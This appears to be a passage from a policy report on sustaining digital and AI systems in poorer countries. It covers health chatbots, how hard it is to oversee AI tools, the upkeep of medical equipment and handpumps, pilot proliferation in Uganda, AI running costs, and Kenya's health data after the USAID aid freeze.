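A deployer can learn from a high score that a gap exists, but not why. This is Masiero's main objection in *The Origins of Failure*. For example, an assessor might find that a system produces formal records while officials rely on gut feeling, without learning why the designers built it that way. The typical situations Heeks described, such as companies selling private-sector software to governments, partly explain why such gaps arise. Masiero wants assessors to classify the causes and trace how one leads to another.

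Her case is the computerised ration card system in the Indian state of Kerala, where she interviewed 126 people in 2011 and 2012. The cards entitle poor households to cheap rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene. Plenty of people used the system, whereas many earlier projects failed to attract users. It still missed its objectives, because its design did not match the purpose of the ration programme. Masiero argues that this kind of failure has become more common as people in poorer countries have grown used to technology. A gap score can miss it if the assessors ask only whether the system suits its users and not whether it serves the programme's purpose.

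Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021), in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, tried to find the missing causes in 64 published articles and reports. They identified 18 broad factors behind failure and 181 root causes, which they sorted under Heeks's seven dimensions. Poor definition of what the system needed to do had the most root causes, with 22, followed by poor project management with 19. These are counts of the different causes listed in the literature, so they don't measure how often each one makes a project fail.

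One example is a claims system that Tanzania's National Health Insurance Fund accepted with critical features missing. Staff had to do some steps by hand, claims took a long time, and the fund had to start another project to repair the first. A gap score would have shown a problem with processes, but it would have been more useful to ask why the fund had accepted an unfinished system.

A list of 181 causes is too long to check before every project, so it works better as a set of prompts for the two or three highest-scoring rows. For each row, the team can ask why the gap exists, and keep asking why until it reaches something a named person could change. In the Thai clinics, the model rejected images because the rooms were dark, which the clinic could change, and because its designers had trained it on better photographs, which only Google could change.

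### Scoring again midway

Most studies of failed projects begin after the failure, too late to save the project. Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, scored a land records system in an Ethiopian city while it was only partly in place. Staff could find land information faster and more easily than before, but some still bypassed the system for personal gain.

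The team gathered views from four groups involved in the project. The gaps were wider in management, staffing, and objectives and values than in parts of the technology, so more money for software would not have addressed the main problems. Lessa and colleagues planned how to make the system a permanent part of the city's work, but they did so midway through the project, so their plan can't show whether the gaps later closed.

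By the midway point, a deployer can replace many guesses with measurements. Three months into an eye-screening pilot, for example, the clinic would know the share of photographs rejected, the average upload time and how many referred patients had reached a specialist. If the information score was 7 at the start and the clinic still rejects a fifth of its photographs after buying lamps, the team knows that poor light was not the main cause. It can then take the rejected images to the vendor before paying for more clinics.

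## Checking whether local staff and institutions can run it

Staffing was one of the smaller gaps in the Thai eye clinics, but the nurses could not repair a failed connection to Google's servers or change the rule on rejected photographs. Running a system takes people to operate it, the ability to repair it, and the authority to change its rules, and a place can have one of these without the others.

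Frontline staff have to operate the system, understand its output and find time for both. Technicians have to replace cracked tablets, restore lost logins and get everything working again after a power cut. An institution, such as a ministry or a hospital's management, has to be able to question the supplier, overrule the output and switch the system off. Tanzania's insurance fund probably had too little of this institutional capacity when it accepted its unfinished claims system.

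*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) recommends that African health administrators ask for two things, among others, before a clinic uses an AI diagnostic system: a documented way for people to override it, and evidence that it works on local patients. The administration then needs someone who can judge that evidence, and international partners may not be able to help. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2026), Ali, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 15 AI and technology leaders, most of them in environmental organisations and a few in humanitarian and development work. Staff were using AI individually, but dependence on vendors and a lack of in-house expertise helped keep it from becoming part of how the organisations worked.

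### What happens to medical equipment

Hospitals in poor countries have decades of experience with complicated machines that outsiders chose and supplied. *Medical equipment in the global south* (Paustian, Gøl and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known count, a study of 112,040 devices in 16 countries that found about 38% out of service. That is lower than the common claim that most of the machines are broken, with some putting the share as high as 96%. The study used hospital inventories from 1986 to 2010, and national figures ranged from under 1% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela. In high-income countries the share out of service is below 1%, according to Imperial College London's *Donated medical equipment inappropriate for developing countries, report shows*.

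The inventories may understate the problem, since hospitals can leave broken machines off their lists. They also don't compare donated equipment with equipment that hospitals bought, although people often quote the 38% as a failure rate for donations. *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* still repeats the claim that only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever becomes operational. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) suggested that range at a meeting in 2010, when apparently no published study had followed a donated shipment from arrival to disposal.

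The inventory reports attributed the problem to too little training, poor management of the equipment, and weak infrastructure, including a lack of spare parts. Staff did not always report faults, hospitals rarely kept to maintenance schedules, and at least half of the manuals were missing. A working machine can also sit idle. *A framework for the management of donated medical devices* quotes a laboratory technician in Ghana who calls a chemistry analyser "a white elephant because we do not know how to operate it", although it had more capacity than the one the laboratory was using.

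*Problems with systems of medical equipment provision* (Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin, 2018) compares donated, purchased and loaned equipment, using a survey of 3,421 items in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia. In the first year after arrival, donated items were more likely to be out of service than purchased and loaned ones, perhaps because hospitals choose equipment more carefully when they are paying for it. Five to six years after arrival, purchased items were more likely to be out of service than donated ones. Choosing the right machine therefore seems to help at the start but not to keep it running. Loaned equipment did best, possibly because the lender still has a reason to look after it. Service contracts made a significant difference only for the most complex equipment.

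More recent surveys have found lower shares of equipment out of service, though in different hospitals. Woldeyohanins, Molla and colleagues (2025) found in *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* that 25% of 2,259 items in eight large Ethiopian hospitals were not working, with a range from 13% to 43%. About half of the failures were due to a lack of spare parts and accessories, and another 17% were due to difficulty installing the equipment. Only two of the eight hospitals gave their engineers regular refresher training.

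Much of this equipment needs a competent repairer more than a replacement. In one study of about 3,000 broken items, volunteers could return 66% to service with local materials costing less than $50. Paustian's team of student volunteers repaired 51 devices in two Ugandan hospitals and gave up on 36 others for lack of parts. The most common faults were blown fuses, worn batteries and other power problems, which will recur after the volunteers have gone home.

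Adding staff is slower than adding tools. *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa* (Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) assessed repair workshops at hospitals in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania that belonged to a newborn care programme, which supplied equipment and trained technicians. Between 2020–2021 and 2023, the typical hospital's share of the listed tools rose from 14% to 62%, while its staffing score rose only from 58% to 63%. Most hospitals still had no technician present at night or at weekends. The typical Malawian hospital had one biomedical engineer and one technician in both rounds. Some hospitals were assessed in only one round, but the pattern was similar among those assessed in both.

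A deployer should ask who will fix the system if it fails at night or on a weekend. AI faults can also be harder to notice than a broken X-ray machine, because a language model with last year's drug guidelines still produces fluent answers.

### Four health chatbots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria

The Frontier Technologies Hub, a UK-funded programme that tests new technology in development work, supported four health chatbots. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) reviewed them for the Hub.

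| Chatbot | Purpose | New work for staff | Where it fitted badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpMum's vaccination chatbot, Nigeria | Answer parents' questions about childhood vaccines and send reminders | Checking the data behind the answers | Said too little about side effects, a main worry for users; many people could not read English well enough |
| Avatr, Peru | Send medication reminders to breast cancer patients after surgery and collect reports of pain and anxiety | Following up patients' reports; recording videos | Two patients needed a carer's help; not available in Quechua or Aymara |
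| Nena, Kenya | Give young adults private information about sexual health and refer them to clinics | Writing and reviewing the answers | Many users expected a free conversation and got a menu |
| Kem, Nigeria | Coach people with conditions such as high blood pressure | Compiling medical content; taking over sensitive questions | Early answers were too long and technical |

Avatr had the clearest effect on clinical work. Doctors at a clinic in Lima learned that patients stayed in pain for longer after surgery than the doctors had assumed. They valued the reports, but a daily pain score is useful only if somebody reads it and calls the patients who are getting worse. Patients liked the reminders, and an evaluation with a comparison group suggested that the reminders helped them keep to their treatment.

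The chatbot Nena sent 1,119 referrals to a Kenyan clinic. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues write that the pilot could not determine whether anyone used a referral, while Frontier Tech Hub's *Sexual and Reproductive Health Chatbot* says nobody did. The clinic was not set up to match referrals with the people who arrived. Users valued the chatbot's privacy and reported more confidence in discussing contraception with partners, but the evaluation relied on self-reports.

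The vaccination chatbot did not get far enough to change anyone's daily work. About 25 people tried the prototype in focus groups in Lagos, and the pilot did not measure the chatbot's effect on vaccination.

Vota wrote that the four pilots revealed "mixed impacts on workflows". The Hub's report does not go that far. It predicts that chatbots will relieve staff of routine questions and appointments, but it gives no staff hours for any of the pilots. It does describe added work for clinicians, who had to keep reviewing and correcting the chatbots' guidance. At mDoc, the Nigerian company behind Kem, staff review answers by hand and health coaches take over anything sensitive, according to Frontier Tech Hub's *From scripts to systems*. This work is easy to overlook in a pilot because the project team does it, but a clinic that takes over the chatbot must also take over the reviewing.

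### The oversight paradox

A tool meant to make up for missing expertise still needs an expert to catch its mistakes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a person overseeing software that reads head scans needs skill in interpreting the scans, an understanding of how the software fails, and the authority to overrule it. Anyone who meets these requirements could read the scans without the software. The hospitals with the most reason to buy it are therefore the ones least able to supervise it.

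*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) summarises several studies of India's ASHAs, community health workers who link households to the public health system. In one, the workers knew little about AI but welcomed it, and often treated its output as infallible. In another, researchers added simple visual explanations to a diagnostic tool's predictions, and the workers widely misread them. Explanations are a common remedy for misplaced trust, and *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that inexperienced workers wanted fuller ones so that they could follow the reasoning. But an explanation that people misread can make a wrong answer more convincing.

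Evidence from Nigeria points the same way, but less conclusively. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 health workers in Lagos answered 15 patients' questions, first unaided and then with ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Most of the researchers worked at mDoc. Clinicians who didn't know which answers were aided preferred the aided ones, and the gains were largest among community health extension workers, who have less training than doctors and nurses. These workers were also the least likely to report disagreeing with ChatGPT. Their typical score for sometimes disagreeing was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for doctors and for nurses. They may have been right to agree, but the researchers planted no errors for them to catch, so the study can't show whether their trust was justified.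 Some of the improvement may also come from answering the same questions a second time.

Training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies, 10 of which described problems such as over-reliance, where clinicians sometimes accepted wrong advice. Other studies found that clinicians dismissed alerts.

One serious reply to the paradox is that the tool may be better than the expert who is supposed to check it. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had language models and local clinicians answer them. Expert raters scored the answers to about 500 of the questions. The two best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and one of them beat local general practitioners by 0.83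 points. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still did better than the clinicians. Some of the gap arose because the clinicians wrote short answers and lost marks mostly for leaving things out. Even so, a ministry could not reasonably insist that a local doctor's judgement is always safer.

Despite the paradox, a health worker can gain a great deal from a tool she can hardly supervise, as long as the tool stays accurate. In a made-up example, a new health worker gives wrong advice in 30 cases out of 100, and the tool does so in 5. If she catches only one in ten of the tool's mistakes, she passes on 4.5 wrong answers per 100 cases instead of 30. Then the ministry changes its malaria treatment, nobody updates the tool, and 40 of every 100 answers it gives about malaria are wrong. She now passes on 36 wrong answers, which is worse than working alone, and she has little chance of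 noticing.

Front-line staff can have limited expertise if somebody else monitors the error rate. Checking every answer would be too expensive. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, expert review would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their evaluators. A random sample is much cheaper. Reviewing 500 answers a month at their full rate of $9.17 per answer would cost about $4,600 and would measure a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. The ministry would need a larger sample to spot trouble in a single topic such as malaria. The results would also come too late to help the patients in the sampled cases, so high-risk questions need a person on call.

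### Keeping the tool narrow

Another response is to limit what the tool can do so that its possible mistakes are few and mild. None of the Hub's four chatbots diagnosed anyone or gave advice specific to a patient. Nena's team decided against a language model because they doubted their data would produce accurate answers. They used AI only to recognise the topic of a question, then directed the user to answers people had written beforehand.

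A language model can also be given a narrow role. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes health chatbots that answer only from expert-verified material. The system forwards health workers' questions that fall outside this material to local experts on WhatsApp.

A tool with a narrow scope still requires expertise, but from fewer people and at an earlier stage. Experts have to assemble the material, keep it current and catch cases where the software retrieves the wrong passage, which is a particular risk in languages with little training data. The same paper reports that in every Indian state that used one education tool, teachers reviewed roughly 800 AI-generated lesson plans for each of six grades, or about 4,800 plans per state. At ten minutes per plan, that review would take one person 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time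 work.

A narrow tool also tends to fail by leaving out information people need. The Nigerian vaccination chatbot gave too little information about side effects, and a parent who gets no answer from it may rely on worse advice from a neighbour. Handing users over to a person is as important for such a tool as its answers, and it works only if that person replies.

Pilots can make that support look easier than it is. When *ASHABot* (2024) tested a chatbot with ASHAs and their supervisors in Rajasthan, a field worker kept in regular phone contact with every participant for three and a half months. The researchers did not show supervisors the ASHAs' conversations, to protect the ASHAs' privacy and spare supervisors extra reading. Both choices were reasonable in a study, but in a permanent service somebody would have to take over the phone calls, and the ministry would need another way to find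 bad answers.

Training people before adding AI is slower but may avoid this. Bhardwaj, *Why Many AI Pilots Stall and What We Can Do Differently*, describes a Kenyan mental health programme that trained a network of volunteers and professionals and added AI only when the network was running reliably. The software automated reports and matched people to therapists, while frontline workers still assessed cases and decided on referrals. The article, written jointly by a consultancy and an AI organisation, gives no figures, so it illustrates the approach without testing it.

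### A test to run on site

The deployer can test all three capacities in about a week at one ordinary clinic, preferably not the one the supplier suggests. The first task is to list by name who will use the system on each shift, who will fix it, who can overrule its answers, and who can tell the supplier to change something. Job titles are not enough, because a post may be vacant. Each person also needs a deputy for holidays and nights. If one person has every role, the system will probably stop running when that person changes jobs.

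The next step is to measure staff hours. An observer can time the current work for two days and the work with the system for another two. The figures below are invented and describe a clinic that uses a language model to draft replies to 180 patient questions a week.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Drafting replies: 3 minutes less for each of 180 | 9 saved |
| Typing in the questions: 1 minute each | 3 added |
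| Copying each reply into the paper register: 1 minute each | 3 added |
| Checking 45 doubtful answers against the guidelines: 4 minutes each | 3 added |
| Supervisor's review of a sample | 2 added |
| Fixing phones and logins | 1 added |
| **Net effect** | **3 added** |

A vendor's demonstration would show only the first row. In this example, the nurses neither gain nor lose time, but the supervisor and the technician lose some, so asking only the nurses would miss the extra work. Dropping the paper register would bring the total back to zero if the ministry accepts the digital record. Duplicate reporting deserves particular attention because many community health workers already do a lot of it. Better answers may justify three extra hours of work, but only if staff have the time.

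The last task is to find out who would notice a wrong answer. In a practice session with no real patients, a clinician can mix ten wrong answers into a set of fifty and ask several staff to work through them. The wrong answers should include errors that matter locally, such as recommending a drug the clinic doesn't stock or an adult dose for a child. Staff should be told that some answers are wrong, so the result will be optimistic, because they won't get that warning on a busy morning.

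When someone catches a wrong answer, the deployer can check whether the worker knows whom to call, whether that person answers, and whether they can stop the system from giving the same answer the next day. Before signing the contract, the deployer can ask the supplier to correct one wrong answer and time how long it takes. If the supplier needs six weeks, the clinic needs someone with the authority to switch off that part of the system in the meantime.

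## Costing the system after the grant ends

Every year that a system runs, someone must pay the technician who restores logins, the supervisor who checks answers, the phone company and the software supplier. Grants usually cover the launch and a year or two of use, and then the bills pass to a ministry or clinic that may never have agreed to pay them. Systems tend to break down after that, as rural water pumps have in the dozens of countries where surveyors have counted the broken ones.

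### Broken handpumps

More than 184 million people in rural sub-Saharan Africa rely on handpumps to draw water from wells and boreholes. According to Foster, Hope and colleagues (2022), in *Investing in professionalized maintenance to increase social and economic returns*, governments and donors usually pay for the pump and assume that villagers will pay to keep it working. Policies across Africa rest on this assumption, although it has often proved unrealistic.

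Donors also tend to leave before the repairs begin. Many donor programmes run on cycles of one to two years that favour new projects, according to *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken*, an allAfrica article by five operations researchers. Murray's *Rural Water Point Functionality* found that 92% of water points less than a year old were working, in programmes across nine African and South Asian countries. A funder who visits at the end of a short grant will therefore mostly see working pumps.

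For almost a decade, the standard estimate was that 36% of African handpumps were out of order. A professional network published it in 2009, using experts' estimates for 20 countries. Some of those estimates were already several years old, and nobody could check their sources. Foster, Furey and colleagues (2019) replaced the figure in *Functionality of handpump water supplies* with one based on inventories and surveys from 38 countries. They estimated that 175,000 of the region's 680,000 handpumps, or 26%, were not working in 2015, with a plausible range of 22% to 29%.

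The share of pumps that don't work may have fallen, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures, because they cover different countries and use different methods. In countries with data from two dates, the share usually changed by less than one percentage point a year. The newer figure is also probably too low. Inventories miss pumps that villagers have dismantled or forgotten, and some count a pump as working if any water comes out on the day of the visit. UPGro's *Sustainable Rural Water Services for All in Sub-Saharan Africa* notes that many more pumps work, but badly.

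Ownership seems to affect whether handpumps are kept working. In Cambodia, 20% of communal handpumps were out of order, compared with 5% of private ones. When a family owns its pump, the people who decide on a repair and pay for it also drink the water. Private pumps may also be newer or simpler to fix, so ownership probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What paid maintenance achieved

Some Kenyan villages now have a company that repairs their pumps for a fee. *From Rights to Results* (2014) describes a one-year test of such a service, which used data sent over the mobile network. The service cut pump downtime to a tenth and kept 98% of pumps working. In Kitui County, where this model has run since 2013, Foster, Hope and colleagues found that professionally maintained handpumps worked on 99% of days, compared with 86% for pumps that villagers maintained themselves. That is about four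 days a year without a pump instead of 51. The average repair took one day instead of 43.

That comparison covers only 32 professionally maintained pumps and 19 others, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Villages that sign up for a paid service may already be better organised. But Patrick Thomson, an Oxford engineer, reports a similar result from southern Kenya, where a maintenance company fixed 90% of faults within three days. Oxford researchers took part in all of these studies, so independent confirmation would help.

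Skipping maintenance saves no money overall because villagers pay in other ways. When a handpump in Kitui broke in the dry season, buying water elsewhere took about 14% of a poorer household's daily spending, compared with 6% for a better-off one. Over ten years, these payments can equal the cost of installing the pump.

Planned maintenance does not necessarily cost more than waiting for breakdowns. The operations researchers in the allAfrica article studied 3,584 pumps run by three charities in Ethiopia, Malawi and the Central African Republic. They calculated that regular visits would cost the charities no more than their existing approach, and could cut the time pumps are out of order by up to 60% in some places. These results come from a mathematical model, and the charities have yet to show them in practice. The researchers also found that a charity short of money would gain little from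 collecting more data, and would do better to spend the money on spare parts and repair teams. Such a charity may also gain little from AI that predicts which pump will break next.

Even a good repair service rarely covers its costs from users' fees. *Delivering Global Rural Water Services through Results-Based Contracts* (McNicholl, Hope and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that supported maintenance for 1.3 million people in four African countries at less than $1 a person a year. Users paid about a third of the operating costs. The scheme paid repair companies only after they had shown results, and a later version of the contract required each pump to work at least 96% of the time.

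The first contracts covered a company's shortfall plus 15%, which gave companies a reason to spend more or inflate their costs. The new contracts match part of what companies collect from users. In *Strategy to 100 Million* (2026), Uptime Global, the organisation behind the scheme, puts its reach at more than 7 million people, including those it helps indirectly.

Bangladesh has gone further by putting government money into upkeep. The 100 Million Initiative's *Annual Update* (2026), from the Oxford programme that helped design the model, reports that the government is co-funding a six-year maintenance contract for water supplies at 1,174 schools and health facilities, and has approved a second district. A charity still pays part of the cost, but the government has committed for much longer than most grants last.

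### Pilotitis in Uganda

Health researchers use the word *pilotitis* for the accumulation of small trials that never become routine services. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* traces it to about 2005 to 2010, when mobile phones were spreading quickly. Project teams often aimed only to show that an idea could work, and gave little thought to what a national service would need.

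In Uganda, the best-known example, about 23 of 36 mobile-health projects in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage, according to *Scaling Up mHealth*. The rest went further, but none of the projects in FCDO's larger count for 2008 reached national scale. The projects also interfered with each other. David McCann, who worked on technology for UNICEF in Uganda, described in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (2012) how hard it was to combine data on drug shortages from two districts when one project used Samsung phones and another used BlackBerries.

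James Zere recounts that in January 2012 Uganda's health ministry sent a letter halting new electronic health projects, subject to an approval procedure, until it had written a policy for them. Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues, some of them ministry officials, explain in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* (2015) that the pilots were largely uncoordinated and that the ministry wanted public and donor money to do the most good.

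McCann welcomed the halt, but some of his readers saw risks. One had worked in a remote district of another East African country, where the health ministry made staff give up a system they used well for an unfinished national one. Another reader described programmes in Tanzania that ended after the test phase because nobody was willing or able to buy the software.

The ministry's consultation in January 2015 concentrated on standards and data. Only two of the 132 priorities that participants posted for the new policy concerned financial management. Each person could post only one, so others may have cared about money without putting it first.

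Health facilities in Uganda used mTrac to report drug stocks and disease cases by text message. Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, report that it reached about 4,400 facilities and fed into the national health database. Over 18 months, the share of facilities reporting rose from about 50% to 68%, and shortages of the main malaria drugs fell from 25% to 14%, although there was no comparison group. Donors provided most of the initial $4.5 million, and the ministry never took over the cost of the text messages, even though mTrac had the government backing and shared data that most pilots lacked.

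Uganda's 2012 halt did not end the proliferation of pilots. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) counts more than 50 digital health pilots in the country over the previous decade, many of them redundant by then. The government was again calling for an end to scattered pilots. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without the halt.

### AI pilots in 2026

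Many AI health projects depend on grants. Launch Base Africa's *Donor-Backed AI Health Tools Proliferate Across Africa, but Sustainability Remains Elusive* (2026) covers a July 2026 study by the consultancy Salient Advisory, which found at least 20 AI tools in use in African health supply chains. Of the five that Salient examined closely, only Distripha earned money from its users. It helps private pharmacies in Morocco and Spain manage their stock and charges them a subscription, so the pharmacies that pay for it are also the ones that benefit.

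Grants supported the other four. One of them, a Ghanaian project to combine data on HIV supplies, has been on hold since 2024 for lack of money. Five projects are a small sample, but IT-Online reports that Salient chose tools with early impact already reported, so the average project may be further from covering its own costs.

The Ethiopian case is the most worrying because the tool has succeeded. More than 5,700 public health facilities use ForLab Plus to forecast their supply needs, and the government requires them to submit forecasts through it. The Gates Foundation, which also funded Salient's study, paid for the development and rollout. Having the government pay is a "long-term aim". If the foundation's money stopped, Ethiopia would lose a system its facilities have to use. The developer claims to have saved $38 million in planned purchases, and if even a small part of that is real,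 the government could afford the system. But nobody has independently checked the claim, and Salient advises governments to measure their existing costs before buying.

Other evidence is similar but more limited. *Experiences, challenges and lessons while implementing a clinical decision support system* describes a project in Botswana that had funding to pilot the medical reference tool VisualDx but not to use it nationally. PATH, a global health organisation that runs AI projects itself, calls most such initiatives fragmented, pilot-based and donor-driven in its *AI and Public Health Dialogue Series Compendium* (2026). *From pilot to policy* (2026) claims that several AI pilots for tuberculosis in East Africa closed when grants for subscriptions and data storage ended. The claim is plausible, but the paper names none of the pilots, so it is weak evidence.

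### The upkeep that AI adds

An AI system needs power, internet access, working devices and trained staff, like any other software. It also brings several costs of its own:

- *Fees for each use.* Many suppliers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so the bill rises as the service becomes popular. Fadoyin, in *Pilot Purgatory*, points out that African companies often pay cloud fees in dollars while their own currencies are volatile.
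- *Replacement of retired models.* Suppliers withdraw old models, sometimes after a year or two. The deployer then has to move to a new one, even if the old one worked well.
- *Retesting after each change.* A new model may answer the same question differently. Somebody has to run a set of local test cases again before patients depend on it.
- *Checks on a sample of outputs.* Accuracy can also drift while the model stays the same, because patients, equipment or guidelines change. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* recommends continuous monitoring of AI that reads medical images for this reason.
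- *Fresh local data.* Drug lists, prices, clinic opening hours and treatment rules all go out of date, and a prediction model may need new labelled cases from local patients.

Villagers know at once when a pump breaks, but a clinic could go for months without noticing that nobody has paid for these checks.

### A budget for an imagined district

Suppose a district has 40 clinics that together receive 200,000 visits a year, and clinicians use a language model at every visit. All the figures below, including the model fee, are assumptions that a real deployer would need to replace with local prices.

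| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 200,000 visits at $0.04 | $8,000 |
| Connections | 40 clinics at $60 a month | $28,800 |
| Devices | 80 tablets at $300, each lasting three years | $8,000 |
| Support staff | Two technicians at $12,000, including travel | $24,000 |
| Output checks | 1,000 expert reviews at $10 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$78,800** |

The system costs about 39 cents a visit, and the model accounts for 4 of them. A vendor who quotes only the model fee would leave out nine-tenths of the cost. If the clinics already have good internet access, the total could fall to about $50,000, but someone should check that the existing connection can carry the extra traffic.

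The table omits the cost of retesting and of updating local data. If experts review 500 test cases after each model change, at the same $10 each, every change adds $5,000. A ministry could run those tests once for all its districts, which would greatly reduce the cost per district.

The $10,000 for output checks pays for only about 83 reviews a month. If 5% of answers are wrong, the monthly estimate of the error rate could be off by about five percentage points either way. The reviewers would probably notice a jump to 20%, but they could take most of a year to detect a rise from 5% to 8%.

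If the district pays for models and devices in dollars and the local currency loses half its value, those two costs double in local money. The whole budget then rises by about a fifth, even if local wages and internet prices stay the same.

A deployer can add the yearly costs to the launch cost to get the *lifetime cost*:

lifetime cost = launch cost + yearly upkeep × years of use

Assuming a launch cost of $100,000, the system costs $494,000 over five years, and about 80% of that is upkeep. A grant that paid for the launch and the first two years of upkeep would come to $257,600, leaving the district to find $236,400 for the remaining three years. Fadoyin suggests spending a fifth of an AI project's budget on operations and infrastructure. That would be an improvement on many pilots, but in this example operations take about three-fifths of even the two-year grant.

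### Will falling prices solve the problem?

The best argument against worrying about upkeep is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026) says that training and running a model to detect malaria under a microscope cost about $180,000 in 2022, while by late 2025 each extra test in a large programme cost less than $0.30. This comparison exaggerates the fall in cost, because the earlier figure includes building the model and the later one covers only an extra test. Spread over 600,000 tests, $180,000 also comes to $0.30 each. Still, prices for a given quality of answer have fallen quickly, and a service that was too expensive two years ago may be affordable now.

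In the imagined district, though, a 90% fall in model fees would save only $7,200 a year, or 9% of the budget. The technicians' wages, tablets, expert reviewers and clinic internet connections would cost the same. The district may also have to switch models and retest to get the lower fee. If a new model halves the fee, the district saves $4,000 in the first year but spends $5,000 on the test.

The result depends on the fee. At $0.30 a visit, model fees would come to $60,000, nearly half of the higher total cost, and it could make sense to wait a year for lower prices. A tool that processes long recordings or many images might cost that much. Before relying on falling prices, a deployer should work out what share of its own budget would go to model fees.

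Redesigning the system could save more money than cheaper answers would. Mukherjee, Sarker and Khanduja (2026), of the consultancy MSC, recommend small models that run offline on inexpensive devices. They point out that the tuberculosis tools that lasted best at scale, including CAD4TB in Pakistan and Bangladesh, ran offline on laptops. MSC helped found an alliance that develops such models, so it has an interest in the idea.

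In the district, removing the connections and the model fees would save $36,800. If suitable devices cost twice as much, the total would fall to $50,000. But someone would have to install updates, as with Zambia's offline X-ray software, and a small model may give worse answers on a broad range of medical questions. Offline models suit narrow tasks best, such as reading one kind of X-ray.

AI may eventually reduce the labour costs as well, by fixing routine faults or checking another model's answers. A district's experts could then review only the doubtful cases and a small random sample. The district should budget for the saving after a trial shows that the automatic checker catches the errors that matter locally.

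### A named line in the payer's own budget

A deployer can check whether upkeep will be funded after the grant by asking to see the budget line for it. The line should name the system, the amount and the years, and it should be in the budget of the body that will pay, such as the district or the health ministry. A letter of support or a plan to look for another donor isn't enough. On the published facts, Ethiopia's forecasting platform would fail this test. Bangladesh's water contract comes much closer to passing, because the government is already paying a share.

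The amount budgeted has to cover the whole $78,800, since a ministry that budgets only for the model fee will have a licence but no working tablets. Mukherjee and colleagues advise involving the finance ministry early and costing the move into public budgets well before the grant runs out. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare in Cambodia* likewise recommends planning for recurring costs and long-term maintenance from the start.

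A district can budget for upkeep and still not pay for it. The deployer can compare what the district budgeted last year for a similar item, such as repairs to clinic refrigerators, with what it spent. If the district released only half the money, it will probably do no better with the AI system. It is safer for the district to start paying during the grant, for example a quarter of the upkeep ($19,700) in the second year and half ($39,400) in the third. A missed payment would reveal the problem while the funder could still cover the gap. The sudden loss of a funder or supplier needs a separate plan.

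If the district can't find the full amount, it can price a smaller service. If the 15 busiest clinics received half of the visits, limiting the service to them would reduce fees to $4,000, connections to $10,800, devices to $3,000 and support to $12,000 for one technician. The output checks would still cost $10,000, because experts would have to review about as many answers to get the same precision, even though the system would give fewer. The total would be $39,800, about half the original budget, so the cost per visit would be almost the same.

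The district should also consider what else it could do with $78,800 a year. At the technicians' assumed pay, that would employ six more people. A health officer who would rather have those staff has a good reason to turn down the system, even if a donor offers to pay for the first two years.

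## Planning for the system's end

A budget in which the district takes over the bills in stages works only if the donor stays until the last stage. In early 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid, and organisations funded by its aid agency, USAID, had to stop work, including some that were running other countries' health data systems.

### Kenya's health records after the aid freeze

KenyaEMR holds electronic patient records, including those for HIV care, for public clinics in Kenya. On 28 March 2025, civil society and community groups wrote to the country's data protection commissioner about reports that the health ministry could no longer control or open these records. They had also heard from several places that clinics had gone back to manual registers. *The Data Crisis Following USAID's Withdrawal* (Powell, Lagomarsino and Melamed, 2025) quotes the letter and attributes the problem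 to how the system was hosted. The government managed it, but an organisation working for USAID operated the server.

According to allAfrica's *East Africa*, USAID had supported KenyaEMR and six other systems: KHIS2 (national health statistics), Chanjo KE (vaccines), Damu KE (blood donations), Kemsa I-LMIS (medical supplies), KMFL (a register of health facilities) and Afya KE.

Accounts differ on where the servers were and how much Kenya lost. allAfrica put the servers in the United States, while Powell and colleagues say who ran KenyaEMR's server but not where it was. allAfrica reported that UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, had confirmed the disruption to the national health information system. But UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) only repeats media reports that national totals were inaccessible. The government's assessment, as described in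 Nation.Africa's *How US funding freeze derails Kenya's tracking of disease outbreaks*, concerns future risks, such as breakdowns and cyberattacks on systems that nobody was paying to update. Some clinics probably lost their electronic records for a time, but the evidence that all seven systems went down is much weaker.

Officials can miss an outbreak without national totals, but a missing patient record is a more immediate danger because a nurse may not know which HIV drugs the patient is taking. The paper registers kept clinics working, presumably because staff still remembered how to use them.

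In May 2025 the health minister, Aden Duale, announced at the World Health Assembly in Geneva that Kenya would move the systems to servers inside the country. The government had already warned in its assessment that this would be hard. Kenya did not fully own some of the systems, and outside vendors managed some, so it would have to pay high licence fees or switch to other software and risk losing data. According to allAfrica, the ministry also lacked the technical capacity and money to replace the donor's systems quickly.

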